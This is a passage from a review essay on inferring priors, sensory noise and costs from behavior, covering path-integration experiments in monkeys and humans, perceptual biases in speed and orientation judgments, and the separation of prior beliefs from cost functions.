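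In *Sensory Evidence Accumulation Using Optic Flow in a Naturalistic Navigation Task* (2022), Alefantis, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues placed the targets 1 to 4 meters away for monkeys and up to 6 meters away for people. Monkeys got juice if they stopped within 60 cm of the target, which they did about two-thirds of the time. Most of the people got no feedback, so they had no way to discover that a belief about their speed was mistaken.

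### Why people go too far

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Observer Model Reveals Origins of Bias*, found that people usually traveled past the target and turned too far. They considered two explanations. People might expect to be moving slowly, which is called a slow-speed prior. Optic flow is a noisy sign of speed, so it makes sense to combine it with an expectation, but someone who expects low speeds will underestimate the real one. Or people might judge their speed correctly but lose some of their running total of movement, which is called leaky integration. The first explanation fits inverse rational control, which supposes that people reason correctly from assumptions that may be wrong, whereas a leak is a fault in the reasoning itself.

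Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues tested both explanations in a model of a subject who maximizes expected reward. The slow-speed prior accounted for people's errors better. The model also predicted that people would begin to stop short on long trips.

An example (not from the paper) shows why. Suppose a person perceives 90% of their real speed. If they stop when they think they have reached the target, they will go 11% too far at any distance. But they also become less sure of their position the further they go. If the target is 16 meters away, the standard deviation of their estimate is 6.4 meters when they think they have reached it, but only 5.1 meters when they think they have gone 13.7 meters. If the reward zone is small, stopping at the earlier point gives them a 14% better chance of being in it, because their estimate is less spread out. The table compares this person with one who ignores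 the growing uncertainty and with one whose running total of distance leaks by 2.5% per meter.

| Target distance | Stops at: slow-speed prior alone | Slow-speed prior, allowing for uncertainty | Leak alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 4.4 m | 4.2 m | 4.2 m |
| 8 m | 8.9 m | 8.1 m | 8.9 m |
| 16 m | 17.8 m | 15.3 m | 20.4 m |

An experiment by Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues confirmed the switch from overshooting to undershooting. Stavropoulos, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2022) found in *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration* that undershooting became more common once trips lasted longer than about ten seconds. Undershooting on longer trips is good evidence against a leak in people's estimate of the distance traveled, which should make them overshoot more on those trips. It is weaker evidence for the slow-speed prior, because in the model the undershooting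 comes from uncertainty.

A leak can also make people stop short if their estimate of the distance still to go fades. *Leaky Integration (And Proactive Memory Distortion) In Non-Visual Path Integration*, a study of blindfolded walkers, mentions this as one explanation for early stopping and a bias in the decision to stop as another. But this kind of leak can't explain why people overshoot on shorter trips.

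Stavropoulos and colleagues' data show little sign that participants remembered the target poorly, which could have produced the whole pattern. Someone unsure how far away the target was might lean toward the average distance, and would then overshoot near targets and undershoot far ones. Participants' stopping distance was instead nearly proportional to the target's distance. A pull toward the average would require a fitted line that starts above zero, and allowing for one barely improved the fit.

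*Sources of path integration error in young and aging humans* separated the errors caused by leaks, biases and noise in people who traveled along winding paths. Most of the error came from noise in their sense of speed, and an increase in this noise explained most of the decline with age. That makes a large leak less likely, but random noise alone would scatter people's stopping places without making them consistently overshoot.

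A slow-speed prior should have more influence when optic flow is poor. Alefantis and colleagues showed 11 people targets 3 meters away and let them see the ground for only the first 0.5 to 1.5 seconds of a trip that typically lasted 2 seconds. The longer the ground was visible, the less they overshot. This fits the prior well, but it would also fit if people underestimated the joystick's strength and relied on that belief once the ground had vanished.

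### Relying on the ground or on the joystick

Someone who knew the joystick well could do the task without looking at the ground, by pushing for the right length of time and then stopping. Alefantis and colleagues therefore used three manipulations to test whether subjects integrate optic flow.

In one experiment, researchers pushed subjects off course for one second on a random half of the trials, moving them at up to 2 meters per second and turning them at up to 120° per second. The researchers also calculated where subjects would have stopped if they had ignored the push.

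| Average distance from the target | No push | Push | Push, if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 0.55 m | 0.71 m | 0.87 m |
| People | 3.13 m | 3.19 m | 4.21 m |

Noticing an unexpected movement doesn't require an accurate sense of speed. People corrected for nearly all of the push and monkeys for about half of it, yet the people were more than 3 meters off even without a push, when the furthest target was only 6 meters away.

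In another experiment, Alefantis and colleagues made the joystick up to twice as powerful. If monkeys had ignored a doubling, they would have gone twice as far, but they went only a third further. A monkey would also go a third further if it estimated its speed by giving equal weight to the speed it sees and the speed the old joystick would have produced. Its estimate would be 1.5 times the old speed when its real speed had doubled, so it would go $2/1.5 = 1.33$ times as far before it thought it had arrived. The monkeys made most of the adjustment within the first 20 trials of a 500-trial block. People, for whom the joystick's power changed at random between trials, adjusted almost completely.

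To rule out a strategy based only on timing, Alefantis and colleagues also fitted travel time as a function of target distance and speed. On a logarithmic scale, perfect path integration would give speed a weight of −1, and pure timing would give it 0. The weights were between about −0.3 and −0.5, but close to −1 on rewarded trials alone. The rewarded trials are not good evidence, because a subject who stops near the target must have traveled for about the distance divided by the speed, whatever their strategy.

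When the researchers removed optic flow altogether, the spread of people's turning errors grew from 14° to 41°, while the spread of their distance errors grew only from 1.11 to 1.37 meters. So people seem to need optic flow to judge how far they have turned, but seem able to judge how far they have gone fairly well from the joystick alone. Alefantis and colleagues conclude that subjects combine optic flow with an internal model of the controls.

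### A joystick that changes from trial to trial

Stavropoulos and colleagues tested what happens when that internal model is wrong. On some trials their joystick set the participant's speed almost directly, as in a car on a dry road. On others it was sluggish, as on ice, so the participant kept moving for a while after letting go. The velocity followed

$$v_{t+1} = \alpha v_t + \beta u_t, \qquad \alpha = e^{-\Delta t/\tau},$$

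where $u_t$ is the position of the joystick and the time constant $\tau$ sets how long a velocity persists. A $\tau$ of 0.6 seconds gave responsive control and a $\tau$ of 3 seconds gave sluggish control. The researchers raised the top speed when the joystick was sluggish, so that a typical target took about equally long to reach.

Fifteen people completed about 1,450 trials each without feedback. They sat on a moving platform and either saw optic flow, felt the platform move in darkness, or had both cues. They braked more when the joystick was sluggish, so they had noticed some difference. But they still tended to go further than when it was responsive, most strongly in darkness.

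Stavropoulos and colleagues suggest that people combined what they sensed about $\tau$ on each trial with an expectation about what $\tau$ usually is:

$$\log \hat\tau = w\log\tau + (1-w)\,\mu.$$

Here $\hat\tau$ is the person's estimate, $\mu$ is the expected value of $\log\tau$, and $w$ is the weight on the current trial's evidence. The average fitted parameters give a $w$ of about 0.51 with optic flow and 0.08 with platform motion alone.

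With these weights, the distance a participant has covered once they come to rest is the top speed multiplied by their total joystick input. A person who misjudges $\tau$ also misjudges the corresponding top speed, and so gives the wrong total input. The table shows where such a person would stop if they aimed for 4 meters and expected a $\tau$ of 1.8 seconds, the typical value in the experiment.

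| True $\tau$ | Cue | Estimated $\tau$ | Stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | Optic flow | 1.0 s | 3.7 m |
| 0.6 s | Platform motion | 1.6 s | 3.3 m |
| 3 s | Optic flow | 2.3 s | 4.6 m |
| 3 s | Platform motion | 1.9 s | 5.1 m |

To fit the model, Stavropoulos and colleagues replayed each participant's joystick movements with the estimated $\tau$ to infer where the person thought they had stopped. They chose the parameters that brought these believed stopping places as close as possible to the person's average for each target. The believed errors then no longer depended on the true $\tau$, but this is weaker evidence for the model than it seems because the fit minimized those errors.

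The comparison with other models is more convincing. A model in which people always assumed the same $\tau$ did as well in darkness but much worse with optic flow. Models in which people carried over $\tau$ from an earlier trial failed too. A controller that had no estimate of $\tau$ and switched from full forward to full reverse at a certain distance from the target also failed, because it predicted a much stronger effect of the joystick than people showed. A subtler feedback rule might do better, though, and the reviewers of an earlier version of *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration* asked for its conclusion to be better justified.

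### What a full rational-control fit adds

This is close to the rational but not optimal behavior that inverse rational control assumes, since $\hat\tau$ belongs to $\theta$ and the true $\tau$ to $\phi$. But Stavropoulos and colleagues take the joystick movements as given, so they do not test whether people steered as well as their mistaken estimates allowed. Their model also takes as given that participants undershot on average, covering 88% of the distance with optic flow. The 2018 model of Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues is also an observer model, so it explains where people stop but not how they steer. Alefantis and colleagues measured how well subjects compensated but did not fit the subjects' beliefs.

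Chen applied the full method to monkeys and inferred their beliefs about position, the noise the monkeys assumed in their observations, and how they weighed rewards against actions. The later study of people with autism also used the full method.

Costs could matter a good deal for monkeys, which usually stop short of the target. In Noel, Balzani and colleagues (2022), *Coding of latent variables in sensory, parietal, and frontal cortices*, three monkeys covered about 89% of the distance on average. Noel and colleagues call undershooting optimal because uncertainty grows faster than the distance traveled. But these trips took only two or three seconds, and undershooting became common in people only after ten. A monkey that stops about 11% short of a target 4 meters away is about 43 cm from its center, within the 60 cm that earns juice. The monkey may be stopping early to save time and effort,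 but an observer model with no cost of travel would have to attribute the undershooting to a belief.

Training may also remove a mistaken prior. In Noel, Balzani and colleagues (2024), *Context-invariant beliefs are supported by dynamic reconfiguration of single unit functional connectivity*, monkeys that had practiced with dense optic flow steered over ground with 50 times fewer of the triangles that produce the flow. They stopped in more scattered places, and the share of rewarded trials fell from 60% to 55%, but they did not start to overshoot the target. Untrained people do overshoot when optic flow is sparse, as expected if they have a prior favoring slow speeds.

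### Watching a target that isn't there

The studies above infer beliefs from where subjects go, but eye movements provide a separate source of evidence. In *Tracking the Mind's Eye*, Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues found that people and monkeys keep looking at where the invisible target should be as they steer toward it. Subjects who tracked it better with their eyes also navigated better, and forcing people to keep their eyes still made their steering less precise. So the eye movements seem to help subjects keep track of the target as well as reveal where they think it is.

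Noel and colleagues (2022) measured this tracking with an index that is 1 when gaze follows the target perfectly and 0 when gaze and target are unrelated. The monkeys averaged 0.73 over the first second. The index is the square root of the fraction of variance explained, so the target's position explained about half of the variance in gaze.

Gaze could also help distinguish a mistaken belief from a deliberate choice. A person who stops short because they think they have arrived should be looking at the ground just below them, while one who stops short out of caution or to save effort should still be looking ahead.

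People and monkeys can also revise their goals while navigating. In *Primate Gaze Behavior Reflects Change of Mind in a Naturalistic Navigation Task*, Choi, Alefantis and colleagues (2026) showed them two targets one after the other and let them choose which to catch. Both species sometimes abandoned their initial choice, balancing uncertain memory against the cost of acting, and their eye movements predicted the change. Memory therefore belongs in the model as one source of uncertainty and need not be a rival explanation.

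Noel and colleagues also looked for neural signs of the belief, and in 2022 they reported recordings from 231 neurons in a visual motion area, 3,200 in the parietal cortex and 823 in the prefrontal cortex. Depending on the variable, between 31% and 58% of the prefrontal neurons responded to how far the monkey had moved or turned, or still had to. Some neurons in the visual area also responded to the distance to the target after it had disappeared. In the parietal cortex, far fewer neurons responded to such variables when monkeys watched the same scenes without steering.

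Noel and colleagues (2024) could estimate the distance to the target from prefrontal activity whether the optic flow was dense or sparse. A signal that merely reflected on-screen motion would be less stable. When they removed the correlations between neurons from the data, they could no longer transfer the estimate from one condition to the other. Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical latent state computation in the male macaque posterior parietal cortex*, also conclude that the parietal cortex tracks hidden states relevant to the task.

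But the 2022 and 2024 analyses relate neural activity to the monkey's true distance from the target, not its believed distance. Trained monkeys are fairly accurate, so the two distances are usually close, and a neuron that tracks one will appear to track the other. Changing how the joystick controls movement from trial to trial, as Stavropoulos and colleagues did, would make the two distances differ. If the neurons represent the believed distance, their activity should indicate that the monkey has reached the target even when it stops in the wrong place.

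## Inferring priors, sensory noise and costs from perceptual biases

Vision researchers first proposed the slow-speed prior, which may explain why navigators overshoot, to account for illusions in much simpler tasks. In these tasks, a person sees something once and makes one judgment about it, so the analyst doesn't need the sequential control models used for tracking. The analyst must still infer what the person expected to see, how noisy their senses and movements are, and which errors they most want to avoid. The mathematics is simple enough to show exactly when two explanations will fit the data equally well.

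### Three measurements and four unknowns

Suppose a person glimpses a target at distance $s$ and then slides a marker to where it was. Their observation $m$ is the true distance plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the perceptual uncertainty. Before looking, they expected the target to be at around $\mu_0$, give or take $\sigma_0$. This expectation is their prior. By Bayes' rule, their belief after looking is a Gaussian with mean

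$$w\,m + (1-w)\,\mu_0, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma^2}.$$

If the cost of an error is its square, the person should aim for this mean. Their hand then adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma_m$, the action variability. Over many trials with the same target, the response $r$ has

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid s] = w\,s + (1-w)\,\mu_0, \qquad \operatorname{Var}[r\mid s] = w^2\sigma^2 + \sigma_m^2.$$

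The responses therefore scatter around a straight line with slope $w$. If $w$ is 0.5 and the person expects targets at 10, they put the marker, on average, at 12 when the target is at 14 and at 8 when it is at 6.

An experimenter can measure the slope of this line, its intercept and the scatter around it. These give three equations in four unknowns: $\mu_0$, $\sigma_0$, $\sigma$ and $\sigma_m$. The slope and intercept together determine $\mu_0$. The slope also gives the ratio of $\sigma_0$ to $\sigma$, but not either value, and the scatter comes from both visual noise and the unsteadiness of the hand. The table shows two people with the same $\mu_0$ whose data would look identical, and what would happen if the experimenter blurred the target enough to double each person's $\sigma$.

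| | Vague expectations, steady hand | Firm expectations, unsteady hand |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual uncertainty $\sigma$ | 2 | 1 |
| Width of the prior $\sigma_0$ | 2 | 1 |
| Variance of the action noise $\sigma_m^2$ | 0 | 0.75 |
| Slope | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Response variance | 1 | 1 |
| Slope when $\sigma$ doubles | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Response variance when $\sigma$ doubles | 0.64 | 0.91 |

Both people become less variable when they see less well, because they rely more on a prior that doesn't change from trial to trial. But blur affects only the visual part of the scatter, which is all of it for the first person and a quarter of it for the second, so the experimenter can now tell them apart. The second blur level adds one unknown, its own $\sigma$, and two equations, one for the slope and one for the variance. This method fails if the two slopes add up to one. Alternatively, the experimenter could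 measure $\sigma$ in a separate task.

### Recovering a prior for speed

A forced-choice task largely removes one of the unknowns, motor noise. Stocker and Simoncelli (2006), in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, used such a task to recover people's priors for speed without assuming their shape. On each trial, a participant saw two drifting striped patterns for one second, one on either side of a fixation point, and chose the faster one. Each of the five participants completed 80 trials for each of 72 combinations of speed and contrast, or 5,760 judgments.

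People tend to see low-contrast patterns as slower than they are. A slow-speed prior would explain this, because lower contrast makes the observation noisier and so gives the prior more influence. To work out how much, suppose that over the range of speeds that a single observation leaves plausible, the logarithm of the prior is a straight line with slope $a$. The most probable speed is then the value of $v$ that maximizes $-(v-m)^2/2\sigma^2 + av$, which is

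$$\hat v = m + a\,\sigma^2.$$

If $a$ is −0.5, a person whose noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1 will underestimate speed by 0.5 on average, and a person with twice the noise will underestimate it by 2. Because the bias depends on both the prior and the noise, neither can be inferred from the bias alone. When two patterns have the same contrast and nearly the same speed, their biases nearly cancel, so $\sigma$ can be estimated from how consistently people tell the speeds apart. Comparisons between contrasts then show how much the bias grows with the noise, which gives $a$. By repeating this at different speeds, Stocker and Simoncelli could reconstruct the whole prior from its slopes.

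All five priors were highest at the slowest speeds tested and fell steadily as speed increased. They fell much more gradually than the Gaussian priors of earlier models, so they gave fast speeds more probability. The noise grew roughly in proportion to speed, except at slow speeds, and shrank as contrast increased. With 18 free parameters per person, the model fit the choices nearly as well as separate curves for each condition, which needed 144 parameters. Two earlier models with Gaussian priors fit much worse.

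The good fit is evidence that a prior and a noise level can summarize people's choices, but weaker evidence that people have a slow-speed prior, because the prior's shape was free to vary in the fit. Some researchers had reported that very fast patterns look faster, not slower, at low contrast. Stocker and Simoncelli did not see this, but they say their model could have fitted it with a prior that rises again at high speeds. Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès found in *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception* (2014) that, at low contrasts, contrast had a weaker effect at 8 and 12 degrees per second than at lower speeds. A prior that flattens out could account for this too.

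It is hard to check a fitted prior against the speeds people encounter, because the speed of an image on the retina depends on how the eyes, head and body are moving. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, a review, points instead to the wide range of illusions that a single slow-speed prior can explain, at least qualitatively. This range supports the prior, since nobody adjusted it separately for each illusion.

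*But Still It Moves* argues instead that people have learned how speed and contrast go together in natural images, so low contrast itself makes things look slow, whether or not it makes them harder to see. If an experimenter makes motion harder to judge without changing the contrast, a person with a slow-speed prior should see slower motion, while a person who relies on contrast should see no change. Stocker and Simoncelli's experiment could not distinguish the two accounts because it varied the noise only through contrast.

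### Biases that point away from the prior

Researchers have applied the same method to the orientation of lines and edges, where the prior is easier to check against the world because a computer can measure orientation in photographs. Five people compared the average tilt of two groups of small striped patches. In some groups all the patches had the same tilt, and in others the tilts varied with a standard deviation of about 22°. People saw the varied groups as closer to vertical or horizontal than they really were, by up to 12°. The recovered priors had peaks at vertical and horizontal, and so did the distribution of orientations in photographs of natural scenes. The model predicted the pooled choices of all five people slightly better when its prior was the distribution from the photographs than when its prior was fitted to those choices. This is much stronger support for the model than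 a good fit with a free prior, because the photographs contain no information about anyone's choices.

But in other experiments, people see lines near vertical as tilted further from vertical than they are. If people expect vertical lines, the bias should be toward vertical instead. Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker explained this in 2015 by assuming that the visual system devotes more of its limited resources to common stimuli and so measures them more precisely. Under this hypothesis, known as efficient coding, the prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of an observation's precision. Here the Fisher information is $1/\sigma^2$, so the prior is proportional to $1/\sigma$. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* uses this relation to infer a prior for orientation from how precisely people and neurons encode each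 orientation, and compares that prior with the orientations found in photographs.

A line that looks 5° from vertical could be a nearly vertical line measured with a small error or a more tilted line measured with a large one. Large errors are more common for tilted lines, so the person should consider it plausible that the line is tilted much further than it looks. This pushes the average of their belief away from vertical, while the prior pulls it back.

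In 2024 Michael Hahn and Wei published a general theory that divides perceptual bias into attraction to the prior, repulsion from the stimuli that people encode precisely, and a tendency to shift responses inward from the ends of a limited range. When noise is weak and the stimulus is far from the ends of the range, the average bias is approximately

$$\sigma^2(s)\,\frac{d\ln p(s)}{ds} \;+\; k\,\frac{d\sigma^2(s)}{ds}.$$

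The first term is the same as the formula for speed, with the slope of the log prior written out. The second term pushes estimates toward stimuli that people measure less precisely, and its coefficient $k$ depends on which errors the person is trying to avoid. With efficient coding, the first term equals $-\tfrac12\,d\sigma^2/ds$, so the bias is toward the less precisely measured stimuli if $k$ is greater than one half and away from them if $k$ is smaller.

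| What the person minimizes | Their estimate | $k$ | Direction of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean of the belief | 1 | Away from the prior's peak |
| Absolute error | Median of the belief | 3/4 | Away, half as strongly |
| The chance of any error, however small | Most probable value | 1/4 | Toward the peak |

Two people with the same prior and the same eyesight can have opposite biases because they care about different errors. An analyst therefore cannot infer a prior from a bias toward vertical without also assuming a cost function.

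The bias also depends on where the noise comes from. In the experiment with striped patches, most of the noise came from the patches themselves, whose tilts varied by the same amount whatever their average. This noise adds to the first term but not to the second, so the prior has the larger effect and people's judgments shift toward vertical. Wei and Stocker's account can therefore accommodate both findings.

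### Testing a prior in a second task

If a prior represents what a person believes about the world, it should affect their behavior in any task where that belief is relevant. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations*, tested this with human faces. Cognitive tomography reconstructs a person's prior over a space of faces from many simple choices, much as a medical scanner reconstructs a solid body from many flat measurements.

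The faces came from a two-dimensional space based on the main ways scanned heads differ in shape. Ten people did two tasks. In one, they said which of two faces was more familiar, and the model assumes they chose the face more probable under their prior. In the other, they picked the odd one out of three faces. The model here assumes they think two of the pictures are imperfect impressions of the same face and have to work out which two. In 90% of trials, the three faces were equally far apart, so similarity alone did not determine the answer.

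The prior can provide one because people expect to meet many faces of a common type. Two faces of that type that differ slightly are probably different faces, while two faces of a rare type that differ by the same amount are more likely to be one face seen imperfectly. Among three faces, the odd one out therefore tends to be one of the two more common-looking faces rather than the strangest.

The recovered priors were complicated and varied widely between people. Houlsby and colleagues found that one person's priors from the two tasks resembled each other more than different people's priors from the same task did, although the difference was only just statistically significant for the odd-one-out task. They could also predict choices in each task from the prior recovered in the other. Priors from the familiarity judgments predicted odd-one-out choices as well as priors from the odd-one-out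 task itself did.

People were not very consistent, which limits how accurate any prediction could be. When they saw the same faces again, they repeated their answer 76% of the time in the familiarity task and 62% of the time in the odd-one-out task, where random guessing would give 33%. More consistent people also had more similar priors in the two tasks, which suggests that some of the mismatch between the priors was noise.

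Houlsby and colleagues also tested simpler explanations. Predictions got worse when they replaced each prior with a Gaussian of the same mean and spread, so the prior's finer details were not just artifacts of the fit. Predictions that assumed people picked the most or the least familiar face as the odd one out were also poor, sometimes little better than chance, so people were not simply judging familiarity in both tasks. The results are good evidence that each person has a stable representation of faces that affects both kinds of choice. Part of that representation could still reflect how precisely people perceive faces rather than which faces they expect. If people see fine differences more clearly among the kinds of faces they know well, as efficient coding implies, they would also tend to pick the odd one out from among the common-looking faces.

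### A low expectation or a fear of overshooting

With costs other than squared error, there is often no formula for the best response. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, train a neural network to provide the best response instead. The network takes a person's observation and parameters and returns a response. During training, a program draws possible true distances from the person's belief, adds action variability to the network's response, computes the average cost, and adjusts the network to reduce it. Training directly on this cost removes the need to calculate the best responses beforehand, which an earlier version of the method required.

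Like the amortized policy for the firefly task, the network needs training only once for a whole family of agents. Training takes about ten minutes. Given 60 trials from a person, the analyst can then draw 20,000 samples from the posterior over that person's parameters in about ten seconds.

Straub and colleagues also checked their network against an exact solution, which was not done for the firefly task. The exact best response is known for squared error, and in 100 simulated data sets, fits with the network recovered the parameters as accurately as fits with the exact formula. Visual and action noise in this model both grow in proportion to the size of the stimulus or response, as Weber's law suggests. On a logarithmic scale, the model becomes the Gaussian observer from the start of this section, with the same three equations and four unknowns. Even fits with the exact formula could not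 separate $\sigma$ from $\sigma_0$, so Straub and colleagues had to fix $\sigma$ at its true value in these tests.

Straub and colleagues then simulated people who mind overshooting a target more than undershooting it. In one example, the penalty for overshooting was about 2.4 times the penalty for undershooting by the same distance, and the simulated person stopped short. Someone who minds both errors equally but expects targets to be close would do the same. When the researchers fitted the prior mean and the penalty together, the two traded off against each other. Fixing either at its true value made the estimate of the other more accurate.

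With an effort cost, one can see from the formula why this happens. Suppose the person minimizes $\beta(r-s)^2 + (1-\beta)r^2$, so that larger responses cost more and a lower $\beta$ means a greater dislike of effort. Their best response is

$$a^* = C\,\beta\,\mu_0^{\,1-w}\,m^{w},$$

where $C$ depends only on the noise and the width of the prior. The effort weight $\beta$ and the prior mean $\mu_0$ appear only in the product $\beta\mu_0^{1-w}$. If $w$ is 0.5, someone with $\beta = 0.9$ who expects targets at 1.5 will respond in exactly the same way as someone who doesn't mind effort at all ($\beta = 1$) and expects targets at 1.215. No amount of data from this experiment could tell them apart.

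### Varying the noise to separate them

The two people's responses stop matching if their view of the target changes. Halving $\sigma$ raises $w$ from 0.5 to 0.8, so expectations matter much less, but effort is as unpleasant as before. The responses of the person who dislikes effort are then about 6% shorter than the other person's.

Straub and colleagues tested this remedy in simulation with $\beta = 0.9$, $\mu_0 = 1.5$ and two levels of perceptual uncertainty, 0.1 and 0.2, with 45 trials at each. They report estimating both the prior mean and the effort cost with good precision. When they used the same total of 90 trials at either level alone, the estimates were less certain and more strongly correlated, so the improvement came from varying the noise rather than from collecting more data.

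Even so, 90 trials are too few for an experimenter to be confident of the answer, though it would often be right. With the noise levels in that simulation, the contrast between conditions that separates the two people above has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, compared with an expected difference of 6. Distinguishing a mild dislike of effort from none would take several times as many trials.

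The simulation used the effort cost, but the remedy should also work for the penalty on overshooting. In the overshooting example, halving $\sigma$ would reduce the pull of the prior by more than half. But it would reduce the person's safety margin by only about 7%, because most of their uncertainty about where the marker will stop comes from their own action variability.

The remedy works only if the prior and the cost stay the same when the target gets harder to see. If people become less willing to make an effort, as they may have with the fainter blobs in the tracking experiments, the analyst will mistake some of the change in cost for an effect of the prior.

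In 2014, Luigi Acerbi, Wei Ji Ma and Sethu Vijayakumar proposed a more general approach, testing whether an experiment can identify the parameters before running it. They simulate an observer, look for other observers with different priors, noise or costs that would produce nearly the same data, and change the design to rule those out. In a task where people estimated time intervals, they found that some designs identified the parameters much better than others. They also found that the inference of a slow-speed prior from speed judgments was fairly robust. That answers the worry that a quite different combination of prior and noise might have fitted Stocker and Simoncelli's data equally well, but not the worry that people have learned to associate contrast with speed.

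### Bean bags, pucks and forces

Straub and colleagues applied their method to recordings from three earlier experiments and presented results for one person from each. They compared seven cost functions. Three penalized only the size of the error, two added an effort cost, and two penalized overshooting and undershooting differently.

| Task | What the person did | Inferred prior mean | Comparison of costs |
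|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing a bean bag 0.9 to 3.4 m | Overshot near targets, undershot far ones | Close to the true average of 2.15 m | Slightly favored an asymmetric cost |
| Sliding a virtual puck 1 to 5 m by holding down a button | Tended to stop slightly short | Very uncertain | Inconclusive |
| Producing a force of 10 to 160 newtons | Was quite accurate | Depended heavily on the assumed cost | Favored absolute error plus squared effort |

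The bean-bag thrower provides the clearest evidence of a prior. The kind of effort cost described above shortens every throw by the same factor, so it can't explain why someone overshoots near targets. A prior that pulls throws toward the middle of the range can explain these overshoots, and the fitted prior is centered roughly where the targets were.

The prior mean is hard to determine for the person producing forces because their responses are accurate. Someone who responds accurately gives little weight to their prior, so only a large change in the prior can offset a small change in the cost. For example, if $w$ is 0.9, an effort weight of 0.9 instead of 1 would have the same effect on responses as lowering the prior mean to about a third of its value. The analyst can therefore infer that the prior had little influence on this person's responses, but cannot determine its mean.

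Straub and colleagues think the puck result means that there were too few data in that condition to choose between costs. The original study, *Intuitive physical reasoning about objects' masses transfers to a visuomotor decision task*, reached a firmer conclusion. It compared squared error, absolute error and a cost that treats all misses as equally bad, and found that squared error explained people's button presses best. Squared error penalizes large errors heavily, and longer presses vary more, so it gives people a reason to aim short. Effort or a particular dislike of overshooting would also make people aim short, but none of the three costs included either, so the study showed only that squared error was the best of those three. The later analysis shows how hard it is to choose when there are more candidates.

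These fits use only one person from each task, so they demonstrate the method but cannot show what people in general find costly. Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2026) address that question in a conference poster, *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs*, which also questions the usual assumption of quadratic costs and Gaussian priors.

### Do people represent priors and costs separately?

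All of these methods assume that the person combines a prior with a cost. But someone could also learn by trial and error to respond with 10 when a target looks 12 units away, without learning either the prior or the cost that makes 10 a good response.

Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, used the confusion between priors and costs to test this possibility. In color vision, metamers are physically different mixtures of light that look the same. Their metamers are different pairs of a prior and a cost for which the same responses are optimal.

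For the Gaussian observer with a slope of 0.5, suppose that in the first half of an experiment, targets are centered on 10 and stopping 1 unit short of the target earns the highest reward. The best response is $0.5m + 5 - 1 = 0.5m + 4$. In the second half, targets are centered on 8 and hitting the target exactly earns the highest reward. The best response is again $0.5m + 4$.

A person who has learned only a rule for turning observations into responses has no reason to change it at the switch, but a person with a separate prior and cost has to relearn both and will respond incorrectly until they finish. They will temporarily use $0.5m + 5$ and go too far if they notice the new rewards first, or use $0.5m + 3$ and stop too soon if they notice the new range of targets first. The two people would behave the same before the switch and long after it, so only the transition can distinguish them.

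Sohn and Jazayeri ran such tests on two tasks that researchers had traditionally explained with Bayesian models. The results supported the Bayesian account when people timed an interval, but not when they adapted to a cursor that moved at an angle to their hand. An analyst could still fit a prior and a cost to behavior in the second task, and might fit it very well, but that would give no reason to expect people to respond correctly if the experimenter changed the targets or the rewards. Predicting responses to such changes is the main purpose of inferring a prior and a cost separately.

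## Variability from wrong inference and from internal noise

A person who sees the same target twice will usually put the marker in two different places. The fitted models explain this with noise in the senses ($\sigma$) and in the movement ($\sigma_m$). Beck, Ma, Pitkow and colleagues (2012) argued in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* that most of the variability in complex tasks arises because people reason from a simplified or incorrect model of the world, which magnifies the variability already in their observations. If they are right, some of the variability that an analyst attributes to noise comes from mistaken beliefs.

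### Weighting two cues wrongly

Suppose someone both sees and hears an object and has to point to it. Her visual estimate has an error variance of 1, her auditory estimate has an error variance of 4, and the errors are independent. If she gives vision a weight of $w$ and hearing the rest, her combined estimate has variance

$$w^2 + 4\,(1-w)^2.$$

The best weight on vision is 0.8, which gives a variance of 0.8. If she thinks her ears are as good as her eyes and averages the two estimates, the variance is 1.25, or 56% more, even though her nervous system is no noisier. She would do better to ignore her ears, which would give a variance of 1.

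Beck and colleagues use the example of a politician who hires two polling companies, one that asks 900 people a week and one that asks 100. If the true approval rating is 60%, the average weighted by sample size has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points from week to week. If the politician doesn't know the sample sizes and takes a plain average, the standard deviation rises to about 2.6 points.

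Many models of perception instead attribute variable behavior to the random firing of neurons. Beck and colleagues object that if each neuron's noise is independent, the brain can average it out. They simulated a network that combined sight and sound. With enough neurons, random firing had almost no effect on the network's estimates, but adding neurons could not remove the extra variance caused by giving too much weight to the less reliable sense. The simulation does not cover fluctuations that many neurons share, such as changes in attention or motivation, which averaging would not remove. Beck and colleagues also accept that internal noise may matter more in insects, which have fewer neurons.

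They expect wrong inference to matter most in hard problems, where exact reasoning is impossible. For example, mammals have about a thousand types of smell receptor and can recognize tens of thousands of odors. The time needed to work out exactly which odors are present grows exponentially with the number of possible odors.

Wrong inference can also reduce scatter. The rule that it adds scatter holds for estimates that are right on average. Suppose the Gaussian observer from the previous section has a prior as wide as her perceptual noise. If she wrongly believes that the variance of target positions is half what it is, she will give each observation a weight of 1/3 instead of 1/2. Her responses will then be less than half as variable, but further off on average. An analyst who overlooked that belief could underestimate her noise.

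### Where eye and arm movements vary

In 2005, Leslie Osborne, Stephen Lisberger and William Bialek repeatedly showed monkeys the same target motion and recorded how their eyes followed it. Errors in the monkeys' estimates of the target's speed, direction and timing, plus a small background noise, could account for nearly 92% of the variance in the eyes' path. These errors were about as large as the thresholds in perceptual judgments. In the tracking models, this corresponds to a large $\sigma$ and a small $\sigma_m$.

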